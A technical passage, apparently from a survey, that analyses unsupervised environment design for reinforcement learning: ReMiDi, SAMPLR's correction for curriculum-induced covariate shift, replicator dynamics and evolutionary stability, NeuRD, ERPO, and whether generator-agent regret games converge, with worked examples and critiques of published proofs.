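In theory, ReMiDi may need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round has to reach equilibrium. In practice, it runs for a few rounds of fixed length, so the guarantee no longer holds. It also requires a way to check whether a history could have come from an earlier level. In a deterministic simulator, the designer can check this by replaying the actions. In a random one, the designer would have to treat the random seed as part of the level or train a model to estimate the probability.

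Irrelevant details can make the comparison unreliable. In the maze experiment, the T-mazes had different surroundings but looked the same to the agent. If each had a visibly different wall colour, every new T-maze would count as distinguishable, and ReMiDi would keep adding them to its buffers unless it had some way to filter out irrelevant differences in colour.

ReMiDi also cannot choose between policies that do equally well on every training level. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of the video game character Mario jumping over a pipe with a dangerous plant in it. One policy memorises the right jump for each training level, and another looks for the plant and avoids it. Both have zero regret in training, but only the second transfers to new levels. This objection applies to a finite buffer of levels. If the design space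 included the new levels, the memorising policy would have regret on them.

Two papers from 2026 keep regret as the target. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* seeks the levels with the highest regret, and better regret estimates like the one it proposes could make stagnation more likely. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* defines mastering a level as eliminating regret on it, but no agent can eliminate regret on both T-mazes.

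### Learning the wrong odds

When an agent can only guess, a designer who knows the odds can still work out which guess is better. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses a task in which the agent must eat either an apple or a banana, without being able to tell which is correct on that level. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns 0. In real use, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.

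If the generator makes the apple correct on 80% of training levels, the average reward in training is 2.4 for the apple and 2 for the banana. The agent therefore learns to eat apples, and in use it earns an average of 2.1 instead of the 3 it would earn by eating bananas. The apple becomes the better choice in training when it is correct on more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%).

A regret-maximising generator is rewarded for causing this shift. An agent that always eats bananas has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the generator produces apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the generator switches to banana levels. If the game reaches equilibrium, the agent eats the apple with probability 3/13 and earns about 2.79 in use, which is still less than it would earn without the bias.

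Jiang and colleagues call this mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. It matters only for aleatoric parameters, their term for features that the agent can't determine from its history. If a sign showed which fruit was correct, the best choice after reading it wouldn't depend on how often each fruit was correct, as long as the generator still produced both kinds of level.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden feature at its real odds and let the generator control everything else. Jiang and colleagues tested this "naive grounding" in a version of the fruit task where the agent first had to cross up to eight rooms and kick open locked doors. Domain randomisation used the right odds but struggled with the doors, and levelled off at a mean return of about 1. Robust PLR did worst, and the share of its levels where the apple was correct repeatedly rose and fell. With naive grounding,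 robust PLR could still build a curriculum with more and more rooms, and its agents learned to choose the banana. The advantage shrank when the real odds were further from the 10/13 threshold.

### Practising rare conditions at realistic odds

Naive grounding is less suitable when the agent needs practice with a rare hidden condition. Black ice on a road is one example. If the generator adds a lot of ice, the driver may become too cautious on clear roads, but if ice appears at its real frequency, the driver rarely practises on it. Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), which Jiang and colleagues developed for such cases, lets the generator choose icy tracks and corrects what the agent learns from them:

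1. Choose a stored track, as in robust PLR, and start driving.
2. At each step, use the real odds and the drive so far to calculate how likely ice is on the tiles ahead.
3. Copy the car's exact position and motion to a second simulator, and redraw the ice ahead using those probabilities.
4. Carry out the agent's action in the second simulator. Train the policy on the resulting reward and next state, called a fictitious transition, and use these transitions to score the track.

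The car therefore reaches the situations that an icy track creates, but learns what would happen next at realistic odds of ice. In the experiments, ice covered an average of 1 tile in 16. After n icy and m clear tiles, the expected ice rate ahead was (1 + n)/(16 + n + m). With this correction, the agent can still use evidence that a road is unusually icy. On a track with 60% ice, the expected rate is about 27% after ten tiles, six of them icy, and about 53% after a hundred.

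Jiang and colleagues prove that, at an approximate equilibrium, the agent's decisions in the situations each level produces are within ε of the best possible given the real odds. Ordinary training on the real distribution ensures this only on average, and an average shortfall of ε could come from a shortfall of 100ε on a level that occurs 1% of the time.

They trained agents for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula One tracks. The table gives mean returns over ten runs.

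| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matches naive grounding at the realistic rate of ice and does better on icier tracks, with statistically significant gains at 40% ice and above. Its agents still can't drive well when most of the track is ice. Robust PLR unexpectedly biased training away from ice, giving agents less of it than domain randomisation did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because clear tracks offer higher returns and so leave more room for regret.

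The correction needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and a designer who knows which hidden features matter and how often they occur. The experiment calculated the probabilities exactly and used a perfect copy of the simulator, so it didn't test how the correction performs when either is inaccurate. "Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning" accepts the need for a resettable simulator but considers the other requirements rarely practical. It gives the example of caves where plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. To preserve that pattern, the designer would have to measure each tile's distance from the exit and know how often plants grow at each distance.

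*Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* presents an alternative called DRED, which trains a model on a small set of realistic levels and generates new levels by blending pairs from that set. According to its developers, DRED transferred to harder levels of the same kind two to three times better than the next best method. DRED reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the result depends on how well the starting set represents real conditions.

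Another approach is to forbid the edits that cause the bias. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses a causal diagram of the task to decide which features a generator may change. In a Sokoban task with coloured boxes, agents failed to learn when four existing generators could change the colours freely. The corrected generators excluded those misleading tasks. This approach requires a correct diagram instead of exact odds.

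SAMPLR does not prevent regret stagnation. It assumes that the generator keeps producing every kind of level found in real use, but Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising generator may produce only levels with irreducible regret. ReMiDi does not correct for how often each kind of level occurs in real use. If the goal in the T-maze is on the left 90% of the time in real use, always going left earns 0.8 on average, but ReMiDi's first round commits the agent to choosing left or right with equal probability, which earns 0 on average.

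## Replicator dynamics and evolutionary stability

The methods described so far choose which levels an agent trains on, and most update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. Evolutionary game theory provides its own update rule, the replicator dynamics, and a definition of stability that is easy to mistake for robustness.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several strategies, and strategy i has a share xᵢ. Let fᵢ be its fitness, which is the payoff it earns in present circumstances, and let f̄ = Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ be the population's average fitness. The continuous replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

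dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The bracket is positive for a strategy that does better than average, so that strategy's share grows. The factor xᵢ is there because new members copy existing ones, and a common strategy has more members to copy. Gains and losses in share cancel out, so the shares always add up to 1.

In the earlier example, wall-followers had a fitness of 0.8 and goal-seekers 0.4 when 80% of the levels were corridors. When the two strategies have equal shares, the average fitness is 0.6, and the wall-followers' share grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When wall-followers make up 1% of the population, the average is 0.404 and the rate is 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004. A good strategy therefore spreads slowly while it is rare. A strategy that starts with no members never appears, because the equation doesn't include mutation.

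The discrete form updates the shares once per generation:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) × fᵢ / f̄

Starting from equal shares, wall-followers make up 2/3 of the population after one generation and 4/5 after two. The discrete form requires positive fitness values, and its results depend on their absolute size. Adding 10 to both fitness values would leave the continuous equation unchanged but would lower the wall-followers' share after one discrete generation from 0.67 to 0.51.

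### Evolutionarily stable strategies

The replicator equation models how a population changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the approach of Maynard Smith and Price, whose main tool is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Let u(S, T) be the payoff to an individual that plays S against one that plays T. S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of these conditions holds:

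- u(S, S) > u(T, S)
- u(S, S) = u(T, S) and u(S, T) > u(T, T)

To see where these come from, suppose a small fraction ε of a population of S-players switches to T. An S-player now earns (1 − ε)u(S, S) + εu(S, T) on average, and a T-player earns (1 − ε)u(T, S) + εu(T, T). When ε is tiny, almost every encounter is with an S-player, so the strategy that earns more against S does better overall, and payoffs against T matter only if the two strategies earn the same against S.

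The standard example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight and doves give way. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the resource or suffer an injury with payoff −C. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the game with V = 2 and C = 4. The payoffs to the animal in the left-hand column are as follows.

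| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Neither a population of doves nor a population of hawks is stable, because a rare hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and a rare dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. These payoffs are equal at p = V/C = 1/2.

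Now let M be the mixed strategy of playing hawk half the time. Every strategy, including M, earns 0.5 against M, so M is an ESS if it earns more against each rival than the rival earns against itself. A rival that plays hawk with probability q earns 1 − 2q² against itself, while M earns 1.5 − 2q against it. M's payoff is higher by 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every q other than 1/2, so M is an ESS.

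The replicator equation leads to the same mixture. The hawks' share p changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so it rises when below one half and falls when above. Members of the stable population earn only 0.5 on average, half of what they would earn if all of them were doves.

### Nash equilibrium, minimax regret and stability

If S is an ESS, then two players who both use S are in a Nash equilibrium, because no rival does better against S than S itself does. The converse is false. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium strategy but not an ESS. A rare group that always plays rock averages 0 against this mixture, the same as the mixture averages against itself. Rock and the mixture also both average 0 against rock, so the mixture has no advantage that would drive the newcomers out.

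An ESS resists rare rivals in one particular game and may fail when the game changes. In the hawk-dove game with C = 4, the ESS is a population of half hawks and half doves. If injuries become more serious and C rises to 8, hawks in that population earn −0.5 on average and doves earn 0.5, so doves spread until hawks make up only a quarter of the population.

The earlier example with open rooms, mazes and sealed rooms shows how evolutionary stability differs from minimax regret. Suppose a population of agents faces that example's fixed distribution of levels, most of which are open rooms. Policy A has a higher average return than policy B or the minimax regret mixture, so a few agents using either alternative cannot spread in a population that uses A. A is therefore the stable policy, although its largest regret is more than twice the mixture's. If every level became a maze, B would replace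 A.

The definition of an ESS also assumes a symmetric game, in which all players choose from the same strategies, so it does not apply directly to a game between an agent that chooses a policy and a generator that chooses a level.

### How a single learner can follow the replicator equation

The replicator equation can also describe one agent learning by trial and error, with the probability of each action in place of a population share. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved this for a simple rule known as Cross learning. The learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a payoff r between 0 and 1. If it chose action a, it updates its probabilities as follows:

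π(a) ← π(a) + αr(1 − π(a))

π(b) ← π(b) − αrπ(b) for every other action b

Here α is the step size. If α is 0.1 and a learner that chooses left and right with equal probability goes left and receives a payoff of 0.9, the probability of left rises from 0.5 to 0.545. Any positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely, and larger payoffs raise its probability more.

The link to the replicator equation comes from averaging over what the learner might choose. Let u(a) be the expected payoff of action a, and let ū be the learner's expected payoff overall. Action a gains when the learner chooses it, which happens with probability π(a), and loses a little whenever the learner chooses something else. Adding these together gives an expected change of

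απ(a)[u(a) − ū]

This is the replicator equation multiplied by α. As α shrinks, the learner needs more steps to change its policy noticeably, and the randomness in individual steps averages out. Over any fixed stretch of rescaled time, the learner's path approaches the solution of the replicator equation. When several agents learn together, each one's payoffs depend on the others' current policies, as they do in an evolving population.

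The theorem does not cover long-run behaviour at a fixed step size. Ianni (2011) points out that Cross learning can fail to learn even a strict Nash equilibrium, where any deviation lowers a player's payoff. Suppose going left always pays 0.9 and going right always pays 0.3. Each time the learner goes right, left becomes less likely, so there is a small chance that the learner never tries left again. In the replicator equation, by contrast, the share of left rises towards 1 from any positive starting value. Cross learning also involves a single repeated decision with an immediate payoff, whereas a maze requires a sequence of decisions.

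Other learning rules lead to variants of the equation. Garrido-Merchán describes one for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the value of each action and chooses better ones more often. A temperature τ controls how much it explores. In a version that updates all the value estimates at once, small steps lead to

dπ(a)/dt = (π(a)/τ)[u(a) − ū] − π(a)[log π(a) − Σ_b π(b) log π(b)]

The first term is selection, as before. The second acts like mutation and pushes the probabilities towards being equal. With payoffs of 0.9 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.3, the probability of the better action settles at about 0.88, whereas under the plain replicator equation it would approach 1. Exploration therefore keeps the weaker action available, but the agent then chooses it 12% of the time.

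### Neural Replicator Dynamics

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) adapts the replicator equation to policy networks, which can't store a separate share for every action in every situation. Such a network instead outputs a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities proportional to their exponentials.

Let q(a) be the expected return after action a, v the average over the policy's actions, and η the step size. For a single decision with no network, the standard policy gradient changes the logit y(a) by

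ηπ(a)[q(a) − v]

Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) leaves out the factor π(a) in the softmax policy gradient and changes each action's logit by η[q(a) − v]. Since softmax uses exponentials, this multiplies each action's probability by exp(η[q(a) − v]) before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. In the limit of small steps, this update becomes the replicator equation. It also works with negative returns because the exponential is always positive.

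The omitted factor matters when a rarely chosen action becomes useful. If an action has a probability of 0.01 and would return 0.6 more than average, the policy gradient raises its logit by 0.006η, while NeuRD raises it by 0.6η.

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner can also forfeit a round, which is never worthwhile. They measured regret, which in online learning means the shortfall from the best single action in hindsight. With the forfeit option, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret stayed constant for Hedge, an established algorithm that is identical to NeuRD for a single decision without a neural network.

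For two-player zero-sum games with many decisions, "Neural Replicator Dynamics" proves that the average of the players' policies over training approaches a Nash equilibrium when both use NeuRD inside a standard method for solving poker-like games. The proof assumes that each policy is stored as a table. If a neural network represents the policy instead, changing the weights to improve one decision can alter others, so the update no longer follows the replicator equation exactly.

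Their network experiments used two simplified forms of poker and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. They added a term that encourages varied play, because keeping an average of a network's past policies is difficult. They also reversed the sign of the rewards twice during training without resetting the networks. Across 40 randomly initialized networks per method, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than the policy gradient in all three games and finished closer to it.

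Averaging also slows adaptation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) shows this with a rock-paper-scissors game whose payoffs change every 3,000 steps. After the first change, the average still contains 3,000 steps from the old game, and another 3,000 steps only halve their influence. A different rule, Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, approached each new equilibrium much faster than the averaged replicator dynamics. It can also increase an action's share from zero, which the replicator equation can't do. So although NeuRD adapts quickly compared with the policy gradient, replicator-based rules are not always the quickest.

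These experiments changed the rewards while the agents were learning. They did not test a finished policy on new levels, and no generator chose the changes. Researchers have also applied replicator ideas to whole policies. Projected replicator dynamics keep every policy's share above a minimum, and α-Rank ranks agents using a model of selection and mutation.

### Evolutionary Robust Policy Optimization

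Paul and Deshmukh (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest*, use the replicator equation to retrain an agent after its environment changes. Their method, Evolutionary Robust Policy Optimization (ERPO), treats each state as a separate population whose members are the available actions. An action's probability is its share, and its fitness f(s, a) is the average return of the episodes in which the agent took action a in state s. The update is

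π_new(s, a) = π(s, a)f(s, a) / Σ_b π(s, b)f(s, b)

Suppose an agent at a junction goes left or right with equal probability, and left has fitness 0.9 and right has fitness 0.3. The average fitness is 0.6, so the probabilities become 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75 for left and 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.25 for right. If the fitness values stay the same, the next update gives 0.9 and 0.1. Left has three times the fitness of right, so each update triples the ratio of left's probability to right's.

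The algorithm combines this update with what the agent learned before the change:

1. Start a new policy that gives every action the same probability.
2. Blend it with the old policy, giving the old one a weight of w.
3. Play a batch of episodes in the changed environment with the blended policy.
4. Use the returns to update the new policy in every state the agent visited.
5. Reduce w by a fixed amount, down to a set minimum, and repeat from step 2 until the average return stops improving.

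Paul and Deshmukh tested ERPO in five grid environments, each with an original layout and three altered ones.

| Environment | What changed | Strongest competitors |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | More holes in the ice | Retrained PPO and A2C, PPO with domain randomisation |
| CliffWalking | A larger cliff | Retrained A2C |
| Taxi | More dividers that force detours | Retrained PPO, PPO with domain randomisation |
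| Distribution Shift | More lava | Retrained A2C |
| Walls and Lava | Lava, walls, or both, in an empty room | A2C, PPO with domain randomisation |

They measured the size of each change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no outcomes in common. If a move that always succeeded now fails 40% of the time, the distance is 0.4. The altered layouts had distances between 0.15 and 0.4 from the originals. In a grid where each move has only one possible outcome, a new wall gives a move it blocks a distance of 1, so these figures are presumably averages over many moves.

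The competing algorithms were PPO, DQN (a form of Q-learning with a neural network) and A2C (a policy gradient method related to PPO). Paul and Deshmukh trained each one in the altered layout, both from scratch and starting from an agent already trained on the original layout. They also included PPO with domain randomisation.

ERPO generally reached high returns in fewer steps than the other methods, and its performance changed little as the layouts became harder. In Walls and Lava, A2C and PPO with domain randomisation needed up to ten times as many steps. Part of A2C's delay there arose because the experiment recorded its results only after a large batch across eight parallel environments. On the easiest altered layout in CliffWalking, retrained A2C did better than ERPO.

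It is unclear how much of ERPO's advantage comes from the replicator update. ERPO stores a table with a separate set of probabilities for each state, while its main competitors train neural networks, and a table can be easier to learn on a small grid. A fairer comparison would give another method the same kind of table. The closest comparison is a preliminary test on a 100×100 grid with 20% new obstacles, where average path lengths were 116.05 for ERPO, 118.00 for Q-learning, 118.41 for the search algorithm A* and 122.43 for PPO. ERPO beat Q-learning by only about two steps. On a known grid with fixed start and goal, A* with a suitable distance estimate finds the shortest route, so ERPO's lower average probably reflects different starting positions or random movement.

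### What ERPO's proof requires

Paul and Deshmukh say that ERPO improves the value of every state in each round and converges to the best policy for the changed environment. Part of the argument is that, if the agent's later behaviour stays the same, an update raises the expected return at a state by the variance of the returns across actions divided by their average. In the junction example, the variance is 0.09 and the average is 0.6, so the expected return rises by 0.15, from 0.6 to 0.75.

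However, a value that never falls could level off before reaching the optimum, and their proof doesn't rule this out. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence to the global optimum for an older method, reward-weighted regression, without using evolutionary game theory. This method fits each new policy to the actions the agent took, giving more weight to those with higher returns. If the policy is a table and fitness is the expected return from that point on, the best fit gives exactly ERPO's formula. ERPO's core update is therefore sound under ideal conditions, but in this case it is the same as an established reinforcement learning method.

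Those ideal conditions are hard to meet. ERPO's proof assumes sparse rewards, meaning that the reward for reaching the goal is much larger than any other. An episode's total return is then a good estimate of the return from any state in it. In CliffWalking, however, reaching the goal gives a reward of 500, each step gives −1, and an episode can last up to 2,000 steps, so an agent that takes 600 steps to reach the goal has a negative return.

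Negative fitness can reverse the update. If left has a fitness of −0.9 and right has −0.3, the average at equal shares is −0.6. The minus signs cancel, so the share of left, the worse action, rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Paul and Deshmukh transform the rewards in a way that preserves the best policy, but this does not by itself guarantee positive fitness. The formula also fails if no episode in a batch reaches the goal and all other rewards are 0, because it then divides zero by zero.

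The proof also assumes batches large enough to estimate every fitness value accurately. Suppose going right is the better choice at a junction, but in the only episode in the batch where the agent goes right, it later falls into a hole and earns nothing. The estimated fitness of going right is then 0, so the update sets its probability to 0, and no later update can raise it.

Finally, the proof assumes that every batch visits every state. A successful route crosses about 116 of the 10,000 cells in the 100×100 grid, and the agent visits fewer cells as it improves, so this assumption becomes harder to satisfy. The full algorithm also differs from the update in the proof because it collects episodes with the blended policy and returns that blend at the end. The old policy always keeps some weight in the blend, so the agent may still occasionally choose a move that was safe before the change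 but now leads into lava.

### Adaptation and the comparison with an ESS

ERPO retrains the agent in the changed environment, so its results measure how quickly the agent adapts, not how well it performs zero-shot. Fast adaptation is useful when a warehouse changes its floor plan and the operator can simulate the new one. It doesn't help an agent that must handle an unfamiliar layout on the first attempt, which is the ability environment design is meant to train.

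Paul and Deshmukh compare convergence to the best policy to reaching an ESS, and conclude that the agent's behaviour is "robust against most changes and variations in the strategy space". But ERPO has only one agent, so an action's return depends only on the environment and on what that agent does next. Without a population of rivals, the claim that no alternative can invade means only that no other policy earns a higher return in the same environment, which is the definition of an optimal policy.

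ERPO starts from a policy that was optimal in the original layout and, by this analogy, evolutionarily stable there. Paul and Deshmukh developed ERPO because such a policy can fail entirely once the layout changes.

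## Whether the game between generator and agent settles

The theorems behind PAIRED and robust PLR apply only once training has reached a Nash equilibrium. Replicator dynamics can show directly whether a small game reaches one, because its equations trace how the strategies of the generator and agent change from any starting point.

### Two populations in a circle

In the earlier example with open rooms and mazes, leaving out the sealed room for now, let p be the share of agents that use policy A and q the share of levels that are open rooms. The other agents use policy B, and the other levels are mazes. Agents and levels each follow their own replicator equation, in the two-population form that *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) gives. A policy spreads if its return is above average, and a kind of level spreads if the agents' regret on it is above average.

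Policy A's average return exceeds B's by 0.9q − 0.5. Regret in open rooms exceeds regret in mazes by 0.4(1 − p) − 0.5p, which equals 0.4 − 0.9p. The equations are therefore

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(0.9q − 0.5)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(0.4 − 0.9p)

Both rates are zero at p = 4/9 and q = 5/9, the equilibrium found earlier. From any other starting mixture, the shares circle this point without getting closer to it. The table shows one circuit that begins with 80% of agents using policy A. The last column gives the largest regret of the agents' mixture at each moment shown.

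| | Policy A | Open rooms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 56% | 0.40 |
| Mazes most common | 44% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Policy B most common | 13% | 56% | 0.35 |
| Open rooms most common | 44% | 87% | 0.22 |
| Average over the circuit | 44% | 56% | 0.22 |

At the start, most agents do badly in mazes, so mazes spread. Policy B then spreads because it handles mazes better, and open rooms become the levels with more regret. As open rooms spread, policy A recovers, and the shares return to where they began.

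They return exactly because the following quantity never changes along the path:

K = 0.4 ln p + 0.5 ln(1 − p) + 0.5 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Differentiating K and substituting the two equations gives (0.9q − 0.5)(0.4 − 0.9p) + (0.4 − 0.9p)(0.5 − 0.9q), which is zero. K is highest at the equilibrium, so a path that starts with a lower value can't reach it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets the conserved quantity in such games as the total distance from the equilibrium.

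The circling also occurs beyond this example. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result covers the replicator equation and a wide family of related learning rules, even if the two players use different ones.

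When the sealed room is added back, its share shrinks because its regret is always 0, while the average regret over all levels is positive. Near the equilibrium, the average regret is 2/9 and a circuit takes about 28 units of time, during which the sealed room's share falls by a factor of more than 500. The shares of the other two kinds of level keep cycling. This matches the general result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues that strategies outside every equilibrium die out and play then keeps moving among the rest.

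The game can cycle only if different policies do best on different levels. If one policy had a higher payoff than all others on every level, its share would rise to 1 and the cycling would stop. Some maze benchmarks may be close to this case, since one good search strategy works in most mazes. In the fruit task, no policy is best on every level, which is consistent with Robust PLR's repeated swings between apple and banana levels. The oscillating success rates of TRACED and ACCEL may also reflect cycles, but they could have other causes.

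### The average and the last policy

The averages in the table match the equilibrium. Dividing the first equation by p(1 − p) turns its left side into the rate of change of ln(p/(1 − p)). Over a full circuit p returns to its starting value, so these changes add up to zero. The average of 0.9q − 0.5 must therefore be zero, so the average of q is 5/9. The second equation gives an average p of 4/9 in the same way. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) uses this argument for games with chaotic paths, where it works as long as the shares do not approach 0 or 1.

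Most practitioners, however, keep only the last policy. In the example, that policy's largest regret could be anything from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on when training stopped. The regret measured during training would be a poor guide to this. It is lowest, at about 0.16, when 80% of the levels are open rooms and 71% of the agents use policy A, but the agents' regret in mazes is then about 0.36.

Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring exploitability instead, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best response to the current policy. His example is the game of matching pennies under fictitious play, where each player plays the best response to the opponent's past record. After 20,000 rounds, each player had chosen heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But at every step the current policy was a single predictable move, which is as exploitable as a policy can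 be.

Real training also moves in steps of fixed size, which turn the circle into an outward spiral. If both sides in the example use the exponential update of Neural Replicator Dynamics and are near the equilibrium, their distance from it grows by about 7% per circuit with a step size of 0.1 and doubles with a step size of 1. A smaller step slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Garrido-Merchán ran the same kind of update on rock-paper-scissors for 2,000 steps of size 0.1. The distance from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.20, and one player's probability of rock drifted from 0.40 to 0.14. The average over time still converged.

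*Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) shows that even the average can miss the equilibrium when the payoffs change on a regular schedule and the equilibrium stays fixed. The proof above suggests how this can happen. If all payoffs double during part of each circuit, 0.9q − 0.5 averages to zero with that part counted twice, so the plain average of q need not be 5/9. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves that the average converges in a class of zero-sum games that evolve along with the players. Payoffs also change in environment design, because the scores change as the value function improves, but neither result describes that kind of change.

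### What networks and sampling add

In the two-policy game, replacing half of the A agents with B agents moves every payoff halfway to its value when all agents are B. But averaging the weights of a good wall-follower and a good goal-seeker may produce a network that can do neither. Averaging the weights of past networks therefore doesn't average their behaviour. To get the average behaviour, a practitioner would have to save old policies and choose among them at random.

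Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, make a related objection to PAIRED's theorem. The theorem's payoff matrix lists a finite set of deterministic policies, whereas PAIRED adjusts the weights of a network that outputs probabilities. The minimax theorem does not apply when the game is defined over those weights, so a suitable equilibrium may not even exist.

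Sampling adds noise to the regret estimates. If p is 0.5 in the example, regret is 0.20 in open rooms and 0.25 in mazes, so the generator should favour mazes. But if the returns are success rates and the generator estimates each from ten episodes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, four times the difference. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 175 episodes on each kind of level. The difference is hardest to detect near the equilibrium, where the regrets are almost equal.

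For a single population, *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) proves that strategy shares subject to random shocks cannot converge to a mixture of all the strategies. If the shares keep returning to the interior, their average over time does converge, but under one of the two standard ways of modelling the shocks, it converges to the equilibrium of a modified game.

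Garrido-Merchán describes two ways to make the current policy converge, not just the average policy. The first is look-ahead, in which each player takes a trial step, finds the direction of improvement from there, and then moves in that direction from its original position. In a game where one player's payoff is xy and the other's is −xy, ordinary updates moved the players from a distance of 1.41 from equilibrium to 3.83 in 200 steps. With look-ahead, the distance fell to 0.52. The second is regularisation, such as an entropy bonus, which may partly explain why the bonus helped PAIRED so much.

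### An objective with a convergence proof

Monette and colleagues build regularisation into the game. Their generator has no network. It chooses a probability yᵢ for each level i in a stored set, while the agent chooses its network weights x. With s(x, i) as the agent's regret on level i, the objective is

f(x, y) = Σᵢ yᵢ s(x, i) + αH(y), where H(y) = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln yᵢ

The agent tries to minimize f, and the generator tries to maximize it. H, the entropy of the generator's choices, measures their variety, and α sets how much that variety counts relative to regret.

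The objective is "nonconvex-strongly-concave". It is nonconvex in the agent's weights, meaning that f may have many separate valleys as the weights change, as is usual for neural networks. For any fixed agent, f is strongly concave in the generator's variable y. It curves downwards everywhere by at least a set amount, so the generator has exactly one best reply and can reach it by climbing. Without the entropy term, f has no curvature in y. The best reply is then usually a single level, and a tiny change in the agent can switch it to a different one.

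In the three-level example with α = 0.1, the generator's best reply weights each level in proportion to exp(regret/0.1). The replicator shares now spiral inwards, and the agent settles at p ≈ 0.42, where its largest regret is 0.23 instead of 0.22. The sealed room makes up about 5% of the levels instead of dying out, because the generator is now rewarded for variety itself.

The regularisation that stabilises the game adds little worst-case regret here, but it can add more as the number of levels grows. The entropy of a distribution over N levels is at most ln N, so the policy that minimises the regularised objective has a worst-case regret within α ln N of the best possible. For 4,000 levels and α = 0.1, that margin is 0.83, which guarantees little when returns run from 0 to 1. A smaller α reduces the margin but slows convergence.

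The algorithm, NCC, updates both sides at once but gives the generator a much larger step size. The generator therefore stays close to its best reply, and the agent in effect descends one fixed function, the maximum of f over y. Monette and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance ε, training reaches weights at which the slope of this function is below ε. Their bound on the number of updates includes a term that grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can multiply the bound by 16.

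The resulting generator and agent are in an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain much from a small step along its gradient. This is weaker than the equilibrium in PAIRED's theorem, in which neither can gain from any change. Suppose some mazes have a locked door, and fetching the key takes ten particular moves, each of which the agent makes with probability 0.01. The agent succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so these mazes contribute almost nothing to its gradient. It can therefore meet the first-order condition while its regret on these mazes is close to the maximum.

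The proof is also limited to the best weights visited during training, which may not be the last. Monette and colleagues leave open whether the last weights converge, so a practitioner who keeps only the final policy has no guarantee. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of levels, a network with bounded weights, a minimum probability for every action and every level, and large enough batches. It also requires a score that makes the game zero-sum, such as the true regret.

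The tested version of NCC departs from these assumptions because this improved results. It trains with PPO, usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones, and often scores levels by learnability, which breaks the zero-sum condition. Monette and colleagues ran each method ten times and report that NCC beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

- In MiniGrid, NCC with true regret did better than the other methods. Its lead was largest on the solvable levels that each agent handled worst.
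- In XLand-MiniGrid, NCC solved considerably more tasks than earlier methods, but only with learnability as the score.
- In Craftax, NCC beat PLR with MaxMC but did about as well as Sampling for Learnability. Both NCC and Sampling for Learnability used a new version of the score, which multiplies the spread of returns on a level by a weight that favours levels of average difficulty.

Only the MiniGrid result comes from a game of the kind the theorem covers, and it is also the most directly relevant to robustness. The gain in XLand-MiniGrid shows that learning the probabilities of levels can work well, but we can't attribute that gain to the convergence proof.

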